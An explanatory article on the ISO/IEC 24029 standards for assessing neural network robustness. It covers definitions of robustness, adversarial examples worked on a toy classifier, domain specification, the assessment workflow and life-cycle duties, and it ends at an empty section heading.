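# Standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks: the ISO/IEC 24029 series

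## What the ISO/IEC 24029 series is and the ideas it rests on

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, which is roughly their ability to maintain their performance when their inputs or other circumstances change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series, and their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepares the text.

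The series has three parts, which share the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* and differ in their subtitles. Part 1, *Overview* (2021), surveys methods. Part 2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), covers mathematical proof. Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), covers measurement on data and is still a draft. Part 1 also covers empirical methods, such as field trials, but the series has no separate part for them.

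Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers already work under standards that require them to justify how they design and test the software in their products. In Part 1, ISO/IEC explains that neural networks need something further. Networks are hard to explain and their non-linearity sometimes makes them behave unexpectedly, so methods for validating other software do not always work for them.

### A neural network as a function

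A neural network consists mostly of numbers, whereas an ordinary program consists of rules that people write and can read. Part 1 defines a neural network as a network of simple processing elements joined by links with adjustable weights, in which each element applies a non-linear function to its input values and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. In most networks the weights stay fixed after training, so an assessor can treat the network as one mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers.

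The standard example is an image classifier, which ISO/IEC uses in the introduction to Part 2. The input is the list of pixel intensities. The output is a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "car" and "airplane", and the label is the class with the highest probability. Many networks first compute a raw score for each class, then convert the scores into probabilities. The conversion preserves their order, so the label is also the class with the highest score.

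Between input and output the numbers pass through layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a simple non-linear step to every result:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

W holds the weights and b the constants. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear step such as this, a stack of a hundred layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

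With ReLU, each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network is a linear function of its input. When the pattern changes, a different linear function applies, so the network as a whole is called piecewise linear. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2^100 patterns, about 10^30. Many of them never occur, but much of the work of proving anything about such a network comes from handling the ones that do. Part 2 states that most current neural networks are piecewise linear. This is true of many image classifiers but not of transformers, the architecture behind language models, and Part 2 discusses separately the difficulties transformers pose for proof.

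### How a small change alters a label

A toy image has four pixels, two above and two below, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The top pixels are 0.52 and 0.53, and the bottom ones are 0.49 and 0.48. A toy network has two ReLU units. The first adds the top pixels and subtracts the bottom ones, and its output is the score for "car". The second does the reverse, and its output is the score for "airplane".

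For this image, the top pixels sum to 1.05 and the bottom pixels to 0.97. "Car" scores 0.08 and "airplane" scores 0, so the label is "car". If both top pixels are darkened and both bottom pixels brightened by 0.03, the sums become 0.99 and 1.03. "Car" then scores 0 and "airplane" 0.04, so the label changes to "airplane". Each pixel changes by at most 8 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

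A perturbation is any change to an input, whether accidental, natural or made by an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose to make the network err. Part 1 cites adversarial examples against object recognition systems as evidence that deep networks contain built-in malfunctions. It adds that these malfunctions are not simple to fix and that the known remedies only partly work.

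To prove or measure anything about small perturbations, an assessor has to fix what "small" means. The usual device in research is a ball around the original input. For an image x and a number epsilon, the ball contains every image x' such that

|x'_i − x_i| ≤ epsilon for every pixel i

This is the maximum-norm ball of radius epsilon, so called because distance is measured as the largest change to any single pixel. All the pixels may change at once, each in its own direction, as long as none changes by more than epsilon. The robustness property then holds exactly when every image in the ball gets the same label as x.

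In the toy network, each pixel can shift the difference between top and bottom by at most epsilon, so four pixels can shift it by at most 4 × epsilon. The lead of "car" is 0.08, so for any epsilon below 0.02 the label is "car" throughout the ball. This proves the property for infinitely many images without running the network on any of them. For epsilon = 0.03 the property is false, and the altered image above is a counterexample.

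Sampling instead estimates how often the label flips. If a tester draws images at random from the ball of radius 0.03, with every brightness in the permitted range equally likely, the label flips in about one draw in 120. A tester who tried only fifty images would probably see no failure, even though one exists.

The gap widens greatly with the size of the image. Suppose that a rule of the same plus-and-minus kind runs over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 pixels), and that "car" leads by 100. Shifting every pixel by one grey level in the least favourable direction moves the difference by about 197, which is enough to flip the label, and nobody would notice the alteration. If each pixel instead shifts one level up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the difference typically moves by less than 1. In practice, random sampling would never find the failure, but an attacker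 who knew the weights would find it at once. Testing every possible image is also infeasible, since shifting each pixel by at most one level already gives 3^50,176 images, a number with about 24,000 digits. Trained networks are far more complicated than a plus-and-minus rule, but the same arithmetic applies within any one of their linear pieces.

This is mainly why the series treats proof and statistics separately. A proof covers the worst case, but only within an exactly defined region. Statistics can cover much more varied conditions, but they give a failure rate, which can look excellent even when the worst case is bad.

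If epsilon is too large, no useful classifier can pass. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey image. To pass, a network would have to label that grey image both "car", because it lies near a car, and "airplane", because it lies near an airplane.

A perturbation can also be bounded without using a ball, and ISO/IEC illustrates Part 2 with two such cases. One is whether the label changes when somebody changes any single pixel by any amount. The other is whether an image correctly classified as a car keeps that label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a rotation looks harmless to a person, but it can turn a black pixel white along a sharp edge, so a small maximum-norm ball would exclude it. The ball is popular because it is easy to state and compute with, but the assessor has to argue case by case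 that it matches the changes a camera or scanner will encounter.

### What kind of documents these are

Part 1 is a technical report, and its stated scope is to provide background on existing methods. An organisation can use it, but it contains no requirements to comply with. Part 2 is an International Standard, a type of document that can contain requirements, and it does.

In ISO and IEC documents, the verb shows whether a sentence is a requirement. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the document has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, from which a user may depart. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. Under the 2023 text of Part 2, a set of clearly defined attributes *shall* determine the domain, which is the set of possible inputs to the network. The training data *should* be representative of the data expected in use.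 A developer *may* compare models using a stability criterion, which tests whether the output stays the same over a domain. A developer who leaves the domain vague has therefore broken a requirement. Training on unrepresentative data only goes against a recommendation, though many engineers would think it at least as serious a fault.

Standards of this kind are voluntary, even when they use the word "shall". They bind an organisation only through a contract, a regulator or its own claim of conformity. However, their possible legal use is considered from early on. The cover of ISO/IEC's enquiry draft of Part 2 (2022) carries a notice to voters that they may have to judge drafts by their potential to become standards to which national regulations refer.

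### Where Part 3 stands

Before ISO and IEC publish an International Standard, their national members vote on a Draft International Standard (DIS) in the enquiry stage. According to ISO (2025), at least 75 per cent of the members voting must approve the draft, and members then hold a confirmation vote on a final draft under the same rule.

Part 3 has reached the first of these votes. It was registered as a DIS on 2 December 2025, and Serbia's standards body, which reproduces ISO/IEC's project record, gives 28 April 2026 as the date voting closed. ISO/IEC's catalogue still lists it as under development at that stage, and there is no public sign of a final draft.

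| Part | Subject | Type of document | Date | Length | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical report | 10 March 2021 | 31 pages | Published |
| 2 | Formal methods (proof) | International Standard | 1 August 2023 | 23 pages | Published |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard | Text of 8 December 2025 | 16 pages | Ballot closed 28 April 2026; no later stage listed |

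Part 2 was published about ten months after its enquiry vote closed on 4 October 2022. At the same pace, Part 3 would appear around the end of February 2027. This is a rough estimate, and a draft that attracts many objections can take longer. Until Part 3 is published, its sentences with "shall" are proposals. ISO/IEC warns on the draft's cover that the text may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard.

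### Which texts are public

ISO sells the full text of Part 1 for 159 Swiss francs, Part 2 for 135 and the draft of Part 3 for 67. Free samples cover much of the two published parts. The Part 1 sample includes the definitions, the assessment workflow and the statistical methods, and ends just after the start of the clause on formal methods. The clause on empirical methods and the annexes on data perturbation and abstract interpretation (a proof technique) are only in the paid version.

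Two texts of Part 2 are public, both incomplete. The sample of the published 2023 standard includes all the definitions and the properties that an assessor can try to prove, but stops partway through the passage on transformers. For the proof techniques and the life cycle guidance, only the headings in the table of contents are public. The free portion of the 2022 enquiry draft ends earlier, in the clause on sensitivity.

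Part 3 is the least finished of the three parts but the easiest to get in full. Greece's standards body, ELOT, opened the ISO/IEC draft for national comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026, and its full text is on ELOT's website. The clause numbers on the site do not always match the cross-references in the text. For example, the clause on in-domain robustness is numbered 6.1.1 on the site, but the text refers to it as 6.2, so titles are more reliable than numbers for finding clauses.

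Quoting Part 2 from the wrong version can mislead. In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC wrote that a domain "needs to be determined" by clearly defined attributes if it is to be of practical use. The published 2023 standard uses "shall", which turns this practical advice into a requirement. Similarly, the draft describes what is needed to compare two networks fairly by their stability, while the standard lists these conditions as requirements. ISO/IEC also changed the meaning of a statement about variations in the environment, such as weather or lighting. In the draft, these are typically not expected to change the network's output, but the standard replaces "output" with "robustness".

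## How the standards define robustness

Part 1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". The draft of Part 3 repeats the definition word for word. The same subcommittee had used almost the same wording a year before Part 1, in a general report on trust in AI.

### The overview of trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), or TR 24028, is a 43-page survey. India adopted it without changes, and the full text is public in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The survey defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It covers ways to build trust, such as transparency and human control, typical threats to AI systems and possible remedies, and ways to assess qualities such as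 reliability, safety and security. Setting levels of trustworthiness that a system must reach is outside its scope.

ISO/IEC left robustness out of both the survey's list of definitions and its examples of what makes a system trustworthy. The term appears only in the body of the text, where ISO/IEC explains it twice in slightly different words.

The list of vulnerabilities begins with attacks. In data poisoning, attackers tamper with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Models that keep learning from the internet are especially exposed, and filtering the data limits the damage. In an adversarial attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model, for example a traffic sign in front of a self-driving car. ISO/IEC describes an arms race in which stronger attacks often make a new defence useless within weeks. It adds that such attacks rely on close knowledge of a network's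 internal structure, which companies usually hide. That claim was already doubtful in 2020, since the survey's bibliography includes a 2018 paper on reliable attacks against models whose internal structure is hidden from the attacker.

Many of the other vulnerabilities involve no attacker. Training data can be biased or unrepresentative, and a model can fit its training data so closely that it performs badly on new data. Radiation can change a value in a memory chip, making the hardware produce plausible but wrong outputs. ISO/IEC also states that most product failures start in the specification phase, often because nobody fully analysed the product's environment.

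The mitigations are just as varied, and include explanations of a model's decisions, points at which a person can intervene, duplicate hardware, and a separate safety function that checks whether the AI's decisions stay within a tolerable range. ISO/IEC also surveys ways of testing, from formal methods to field trials. For robustness, the main advice is to train on large datasets that include noisy data. This advice is limited, because such training can help against noise that resembles the noise in training but not against hardware faults such as a faulty memory chip.

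Like Part 1, TR 24028 is a technical report, so companies don't have to follow its mitigations and auditors can't certify compliance with it. ISO/IEC wrote it partly to help standards committees find gaps, and concluded that quantifiable measurements of AI quality did not yet exist. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the first edition as current, with no revision or replacement under way.

### Reliability, resilience and robustness

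TR 24028 treats reliability, resilience and robustness as three aspects of a system's ability to do its task, such as flagging signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays.

Reliability is the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specific period. The detector is reliable if it works as intended all year on the hospital's own X-ray machine. ISO/IEC restates this as giving the same outputs for the same inputs, which is a much weaker requirement because a network with fixed weights normally meets it even when its outputs are wrong.

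Resilience is the ability to recover quickly after an incident. The detector is resilient if it is running again ten minutes after the server crashes, even if it runs more slowly than before.

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, including outside interference and harsh environments. A robust detector would be as accurate on images from another hospital as on images from the hospital where it was developed. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, robustness "encompasses" both of the other qualities.

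### Four documents, one phrase

| Document | Robustness is | Its relation to reliability |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 (2020) | An ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", and in a later clause "under any condition" | Robustness includes reliability |
| Part 1 (2021) | An ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" | Listed beside reliability as a separate desirable property |
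| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | An ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" | None in the definition |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2022 draft) | The degree to which a system can maintain performance "under any circumstances" | Robustness is a part of reliability |

ISO/IEC 22989 sets out general AI vocabulary, and the draft of Part 3 takes its terms from it. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a tree of characteristics that buyers and developers can use to write requirements and check that none are missing. Its enquiry draft, *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), cites 22989 as the source of its definition of robustness, but notes that it changed the definition from having the property to the degree to which a system has it.

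Measuring the "degree" of robustness still requires a list of circumstances. If "any" means every possible circumstance, the degree of robustness is the system's performance in the worst one, such as a power cut or an input of pure noise, where every system performs equally badly. If "any" means an average over circumstances, someone has to decide how often each one occurs.

The documents also differ on whether robustness is part of reliability or the reverse. TR 24028 treats robustness as the broader quality. This follows from its definitions, since a system that performs under any circumstances also performs under the stated ones. In a guide to evaluating AI systems, however, ISO/IEC (2024) lists robustness under reliability, next to maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. This is probably because the quality model in 25059 extends an older one for ordinary software,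 which already had a branch for reliability.

The difference could matter in a contract. A buyer who asks for a "reliable" system is also asking for robustness if the contract uses the 25059 definition, but only for performance under stated conditions if it uses the one in TR 24028. European buyers are more likely to encounter the 25059 definition, because the European standards body CEN approved that standard without changes as ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). The definition may change, since the edition that ISO/IEC (2023) published is already due for revision and voting on a draft of the second edition has closed.

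### Why nobody can test "any circumstances"

Taken literally, the definition requires a tester to show that the tuberculosis detector performs under any circumstances, including on blank images, photographs of cats and images from a damaged X-ray plate. No detector would pass this test. In practice, testers pick a few conditions and ignore the rest. A detector can then pass, but the word "robust" in the report is uninformative unless the report names those conditions.

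"Level of performance" is just as open to interpretation, because whether a system has maintained it depends on which measure the tester chose. Suppose the detector screens 1,000 people at each of two hospitals, and 20 people at each have tuberculosis. At the first hospital it detects 18 of the 20 cases and wrongly flags 49 healthy people. At the second it detects only 10 cases and wrongly flags 41 healthy people. It is right about 949 people at both hospitals, so its accuracy stays at 94.9 per cent, but its recall, the share of real cases it detects, falls from 90 to 50 per cent.

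The definition also sets no minimum level of performance. A detector that never flags anybody has a recall of zero in every hospital, so it maintains its level. ISO/IEC addresses this in the draft of Part 3 by treating robustness as building on an existing level of performance, which testers have to measure first.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask what should be robust and what it should be robust to. They start from the intuition that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. Which changes and outputs matter, and how small the changes should be, depends on the system and its use. They conclude that a system can be robust in one context and not in another, and they argue that EU law needs standards that specify more of these details.

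ISO/IEC narrows the phrase too, whenever it turns to actual tasks. TR 24028 has a version of robustness for each of four:

- For interpolation, such as estimating a temperature between two measurements, the size of the response should be acceptable on any *valid* input.
- For classification, the system should assign classes consistently on known inputs and on inputs within a *certain* range.
- For solving a problem, the solution should still work after an *acceptable* change to the problem.
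- For scoring, the confidence measures should be consistent on known inputs and on inputs within an *acceptable* range.

Only the definition for interpolation still uses the word "any", and it applies the word only to valid inputs. But adjectives such as "valid" only mark where an assessor has to supply a number or a list. The draft of Part 3 makes this the first step of an assessment, in which somebody specifies the perturbations that the system should withstand, given its domain.

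### Robustness as a relation with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a general account of what has to be filled in. They are philosophers of science at the University of Tübingen, and they wanted a definition that would cover the many separate meanings of robustness in machine learning research. In their view nothing is simply robust. A claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies four things:

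- The **target** is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's performance, a single prediction or an explanation of that prediction.
- The **modifier** is whatever changes, such as the lighting, the patients or the choice of training data.
- The **domain** is the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers.
- The **tolerance** is how far the target may move.

Freiesleben and Grote use "domain" for a set of changes, called the modifier domain below. In the ISO/IEC series, the word means the set of possible inputs to the network.

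They also put the definition as a formula. T is the target, M the modifier, D the modifier domain and alpha the tolerance. The target is robust if and only if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ alpha for every m in D

Here d measures the distance between the target's current value and its value after setting the modifier to m. In the toy image classifier of the previous section, the target is the label, the modifier is the brightness of the pixels, the modifier domain is every change of at most epsilon per pixel, and the tolerance is zero.

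The "do" comes from research on causality and distinguishes changing something from observing it. For example, hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move. If the tuberculosis detector does worse on portable images in the hospital's records, the cause may be the machine or the patients. "Do" refers to what would happen if the same patients were imaged on the other machine. Freiesleben and Grote concede that causal language is excessive when the target is a purely mathematical function of the modifier, as in the toy network, but it is justified when the modifier is something in the world.

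Tamponi and colleagues have since built on this framework, and *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) cites it as a unified analysis of robustness.

### The four parts applied to a tuberculosis detector

Freiesleben and Grote work through a program that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The same approach carries over to tuberculosis, here with invented numbers:

| Part of the claim | Choice for the tuberculosis detector |
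|---|---|
| Target | Recall, which is 90 per cent on the machine that produced the training images |
| Modifier | The make of X-ray machine |
| Modifier domain | Four other makes: A, B, C and D |
| Tolerance | 3 percentage points |

Suppose that large tests give a recall of 91 per cent on make A, 89 on B, 88 on C and 84 on D. The change on D is 6 points, so the detector is not robust. It would be robust if the hospital never bought make D and removed it from the modifier domain, or if the tolerance rose to 6 points, though a clinic would need a good reason to accept the higher tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote note that a tool for clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

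Changing the target from recall to individual predictions can also reverse the verdict. Recall can stay at 90 per cent even if the detector misses ten patients it used to catch and catches ten it used to miss. The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a 6-point rise in recall would exceed the tolerance just as a 6-point fall would. An assessor who objects only to losses should measure the drop instead.

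The modifier is the hardest to choose, because developers often do not know what their model relies on. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model whose good results depended partly on incidental features such as hooks at the edges of the X-ray images. A test that varied only the make of X-ray machine could miss this if the hooks appeared in every image. Patients can also react to the model. If a hospital uses predictions to decide who gets treatment first, some high-risk patients may avoid that hospital, and the model then works on a different population from the one its developers had in mind.

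A completed claim can therefore be precise and still omit the circumstance that matters. The four parts list what an assessor should record but provide little guidance on choosing what to enter for each.

### The case for a broad definition

This limitation is also the best argument for the words "any circumstances" in the definition. ISO/IEC explains in a note to the definition that Part 1 deals mainly with changes in input data, but that the definition is broader so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances.

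If the definition covered only changes to the input, it would exclude a memory fault that altered one of the detector's weights. The detector could then misdiagnose an unchanged X-ray, yet the manufacturer could truthfully call the product robust. A definition based on pixels would work for hospitals and carmakers but not for speech, text or tables of bank data. ISO/IEC would then need a separate definition for every sector, and another whenever engineers found a new cause of failure.

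Because the definition covers "any circumstances", a customer or regulator can also ask a developer to justify leaving some out. A closed list would let the developer ignore anything not on it. Such questions matter even more if ISO/IEC is right that errors in a specification occur especially when the analysis of the environment is incomplete.

The argument works only if somebody then narrows the definition and records how. Otherwise the supplier of the tuberculosis detector could test four makes of machine, quote the definition and advertise a product that performs "under any circumstances". An assessor has to find the target, the changes and the tolerance that the claim is based on, and treat everything else as untested.

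## How an assessment is set up: goals, domain and life cycle

To check a claim of robustness, an assessor needs to know what the developer decided to test, how, and what result would have counted as a failure. Part 1 describes a typical six-step workflow in which these decisions come before testing.

### The six steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State goals | The question of how robust the system has to be | Targets to test, metrics and decision criteria |
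| 2. Plan | The goals and criteria | A testing protocol |
| 3. Test | The protocol and the test data | Raw outcomes |
| 4. Analyse | The outcomes and the metrics from step 1 | Results |
| 5. Interpret | The results | An explanation that can inform a decision |
| 6. Decide | The explanation and the criteria from step 1 | A decision, or a return to an earlier step |

Suppose a company makes a face detector for automatic passport gates. The goal is for the detector to find at least 98 per cent of faces when the lights are at half strength (step 1). The company plans to photograph 1,000 volunteers at a real gate under dim lights (step 2) and does so (step 3). The detector finds 965 faces, or 96.5 per cent (step 4). Most of the 35 people it misses are wearing hats, which shade their eyes (step 5). The detector has missed its goal (step 6), so the company returns to an earlier step.

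The testing protocol from step 2 sets out the rationale, objectives, design, proposed analysis, methodology, monitoring, conduct and record-keeping of the tests. ISO/IEC refers readers who want more detail on its contents to the definition of a clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, the standard for testing medical devices on people. Medical researchers write such a plan before they enrol patients, partly so that they can't choose the analysis that makes the results look best afterwards. A robustness protocol can serve the same purpose if the company writes it before the test and keeps to it.

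An assessment needs a specific goal. ISO/IEC's example of a badly defined goal is that a trained network must be robust to inputs unlike its training data. A network could meet this goal fully or fail it completely, depending on which inputs the tester chose. The example of a well-defined goal starts with almost the same sentence, then adds that the inputs come from the same domain as the training data and refers to a list of possible metrics. This is an improvement, but the goal still doesn't commit the tester to one metric or set a limit on the acceptable loss of performance, and it is less specific than the passport company's goal.

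The return loop is the weakest part of the workflow. When a system fails, ISO/IEC suggests adding goals, modifying or adding metrics, considering other aspects to measure, or re-planning the tests. The list is open-ended, but every item on it changes the assessment rather than the network. This is sometimes right, as when the passport company learns that it needs a goal for hats. But the workflow sets no limit on the number of rounds, so a company could also keep testing until its system passes. If a detector falls slightly short of its target but has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The draft of Part 3 would require developers to fix their thresholds before the assessment, which would stop them from lowering the thresholds afterwards but not from repeating the tests.

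### Describing the domain

A goal such as "98 per cent of faces" also does not specify which faces count. In Part 2, ISO/IEC defines a network's domain as the set of its possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any property that a person or machine can distinguish, such as the size of a face or the length of a sentence. A developer can also vary attributes to produce new inputs from old ones, for example by turning the head further in a photograph. ISO/IEC recommends bounding each attribute in the robustness specification, so that the developer knows how far to vary it.

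ISO/IEC illustrates the definition with face capture:

- A face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels.
- More than 70 per cent of the face is typically visible.
- The network detects half-profile faces less accurately, provided that most facial features are visible.
- The network performs best with the camera at face height, and worse beyond 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

An assessor can use the limits on size and visibility to decide whether a photograph belongs to the domain, but not the statements about half-profiles and camera angle, which describe how well the network performs. If the network detects fewer faces from 35 degrees above, the assessor can't tell whether it has failed inside the domain or the photographs are outside it. Defining the domain by performance also invites circular reasoning, because a developer who draws the boundary where performance starts to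 drop will always find the network robust.

The list also omits lighting, so a company that copied it unchanged would have no reason to test its passport gates in dim light. ISO/IEC offers the list only as an example, and elsewhere Part 2 names lighting among the things that vary in medical imaging and driving.

### Bounded domains and meaningless pixels

Part 2 defines a bounded domain as a set containing a finite number of objects. This differs from the meaning in mathematics, where a bounded set stays within finite limits but can have infinitely many members, as the numbers from 0 to 1 do. Eight-bit colour images of a fixed size form a bounded domain, but English sentences don't, because anyone can make a sentence longer by adding another clause. In the 2022 draft, an unbounded domain "can be" infinite, which ISO/IEC changed to "is" in the published standard.

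Whether a domain is bounded under this definition is a poor guide to how hard an assessment will be. The toy images in the first section, whose pixels could take any brightness from 0 to 1, form an unbounded domain, yet one line of arithmetic proved a property for infinitely many of them. The 8-bit colour images of 224 by 224 pixels form a bounded domain, but there are far too many of them to test. Because computers store every number with a limited number of digits, the toy images could be counted as a bounded domain too, but so could any set of fixed-size inputs, and the term would then exclude only inputs of unlimited length. ISO/IEC's rules for describing a domain don't depend on the definition. They require a finite number of clearly defined attributes and recommend limits on each.

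Choosing meaningful attributes is a more serious difficulty. An aircraft's collision avoidance system receives quantities such as the distance to another aircraft, and an engineer can state which distances are valid. ISO/IEC acknowledges that this is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning alone. In a large collection of passport photographs, almost every pixel is dark in some pictures and bright in others. A developer who set limits pixel by pixel would therefore have to allow nearly the full range of brightness for every pixel, and the resulting domain would include images of pure static.

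Attributes such as camera angle avoid this problem but create another, because the network receives only pixels. To prove or test anything about angles, someone has to work out how each angle changes the pixels. Simple geometry is enough for rotating a flat image, but turning a head requires a three-dimensional model of the face or many photographs. ISO/IEC advises verifying "relevant proxy specifications", which means stating a mathematical change that stands in for the real one, so the result depends on how closely the two match.

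### Finding the perturbations

The draft of Part 3 describes two ways to find the perturbations that an assessment should cover. In the top-down process, the developer starts from the intended domain and divides it up. For a self-driving car, the developer would split the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, and could then split weather into rain, fog and snow. In the bottom-up process, the developer collects data on failures in the field and looks for kinds of perturbation that nobody had thought of.

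ISO/IEC recommends the top-down process at inception, when there is no system to observe. The developer should formally describe the type, variability and intensity of each challenge and justify the choices. During design and development, developers can adjust the risks and the domain based on what they learn. ISO/IEC calls this a typical bottom-up approach.

The top-down process can start early but covers only problems that people can imagine in advance, while the bottom-up process can reveal unexpected problems, but only after something has gone wrong. The passport company found its problem with hats because it photographed real volunteers. If it had darkened existing photographs on a computer, it would have dimmed the whole face evenly and probably missed the shadow cast by a hat brim.

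Once the developer has listed the perturbations, ISO/IEC requires testing each one separately "whenever possible" and testing "meaningful combinations". The toy classifier from the first section shows why separate tests aren't enough. Its image scores 0.08 higher for "car" than for "airplane". Darkening the two top pixels by 0.03 each reduces the lead to 0.02, and so does brightening the two bottom pixels by the same amount. The classifier passes both tests, but the two changes together change the label to "airplane".

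Testing every combination of perturbations quickly becomes impractical. Ten perturbations give 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. With five intensities for each perturbation, there are about 60 million settings. ISO/IEC therefore reasonably asks only for meaningful combinations, but it doesn't explain how to recognise one. A sensible developer would probably start with conditions that share a cause, such as rain and poor light, and with those that came closest to causing failure on their own.

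### From inception to retirement

Part 2 covers the use of formal methods in four stages of a system's life: design and development, verification and validation, deployment, and operation. The draft of Part 3 adds inception, re-evaluation and retirement. Its main duties are:

| Stage | What the developer does | Verb in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | States the robustness objectives and how to measure them | Shall |
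| Design and development | Describes the data and sets thresholds for newly found risks | Shall |
| Verification and validation | Tests each part of the domain against its own threshold | Shall |
| Deployment | Checks the effect of new arithmetic or technology | Should |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collects data from actual use and retests | Shall |
| Re-evaluation | Repeats the earlier assessments and documents what has changed | Shall |
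| Retirement | Makes a final assessment for the record | Should |

The duty to test each part of the domain matters because an average can hide a weak spot. Suppose the face detector finds only 85 per cent of faces photographed from a steep angle, which make up a twentieth of the total, and 98.7 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate is still 98 per cent. Developers who divide the data into regions have to justify the division, since they could otherwise hide a weak spot inside a larger region. ISO/IEC also advises keeping the test data as independent in meaning from the training data as is practical. Two consecutive video frames, for example, are not independent in this sense, because they show almost the same picture.

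During operation, retesting checks whether people still use the system in the domain for which the developer validated it. The thresholds stay the same, and the frequency depends on the risk. Retesting a face detector is hard because a gate that misses a face may leave no record of the error unless somebody reviews the pictures. If the network keeps learning after release, the developer has to assess it on both new and old data, since it can lose earlier abilities while acquiring new ones.

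Re-evaluation repeats the original verification and documents how the network and the domain have changed. The final assessment at retirement can help whoever designs the replacement, though not the system's own users.

### Moving a network to other hardware

Developers often train a network on large, precise processors and then adapt it for a cheaper chip. One common method is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. The adapted network computes a slightly different function, so evidence about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. In an extreme case, a chip that rounded brightness to one decimal place would read all four pixels of the toy image as 0.5, and "car" would no longer lead.

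Even the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the sum. If it keeps three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does adding another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A new processor or software library may reorder sums to save time. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change the label of an input for which two classes have almost equal scores. Similar rounding errors affect the programs that produce proofs.

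Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 lists numerical precision and quantized weights among the settings that testers can vary. The draft of Part 3 recommends a statistical check that the adapted network still meets the thresholds from verification. Anyone who makes this check must consider, where applicable, each type of operation in the network and any reordering of expressions. A recommendation is surprisingly weak here, because the adapted network is the version that customers will use.

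### Perturbations that nobody listed

All of these duties apply to the perturbations and attributes that somebody has written down. Part 1 has an annex of examples, in which ISO/IEC lists seven kinds of change to images:

- noise
- brightening
- vibration and rotation
- atmospheric turbulence
- blurring
- blooming, where a bright light spills into neighbouring pixels
- smear, where it leaves a streak

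For sound, the annex covers audible and ultrasonic attacks. It has no separate entries for text, tabular data or industrial sensor readings. A longer annex would help, but no list could cover every use. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC acknowledges that even the possible ways of specifying the circumstances depend too much on the use case to be listed exhaustively.

Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), engineers who work with such sensors, argue in *Industrial AI Robustness Card* that Part 1 is too general to give industrial developers a concrete protocol, and that the worst-case proofs in Part 2 don't suit most industrial uses. They propose a short form that developers fill in by following a fixed procedure. The developer first defines an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model should work well, either by setting limits for each sensor or by estimating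 where the training data lie. Next, the developer compiles a catalogue of stress tests, preferably from real batches and machines, and otherwise from simulated faults. The developer then measures how far each scenario departs from the training data and looks for parts of the domain that the data don't cover.

Windmann and colleagues tried the form on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. Most of the work was organising the data and scenarios at the start, and they could largely automate the rest. One simulated case is weak evidence that the form would find important failures in a factory. The search for gaps does improve on ISO/IEC's workflow, because it can show that the model's data include no examples of a certain combination of heat and acidity, though it can't show the importance of something no sensor measures, such as a change of raw-material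 supplier.

Passing the listed tests is also poor evidence of robustness to anything they don't cover. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and concludes that evidence of robustness under one type of change doesn't establish robustness under all other types. Tests of the network alone may also miss failures caused by interactions between a model and the software around it.

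Owotogbe and colleagues' own project shows how easily a careful list can omit something. From the 74 studies they derived 43 requirements for a framework for auditing robustness, then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the ratings were favourable, but the practitioners also noticed that no requirement covered components controlled by outside suppliers, so the researchers added one as the forty-fourth. Before the tests begin, a developer can check a list of perturbations for similar omissions by showing it to the people who will install, operate and repair the system.

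## Stating the property to be proved: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

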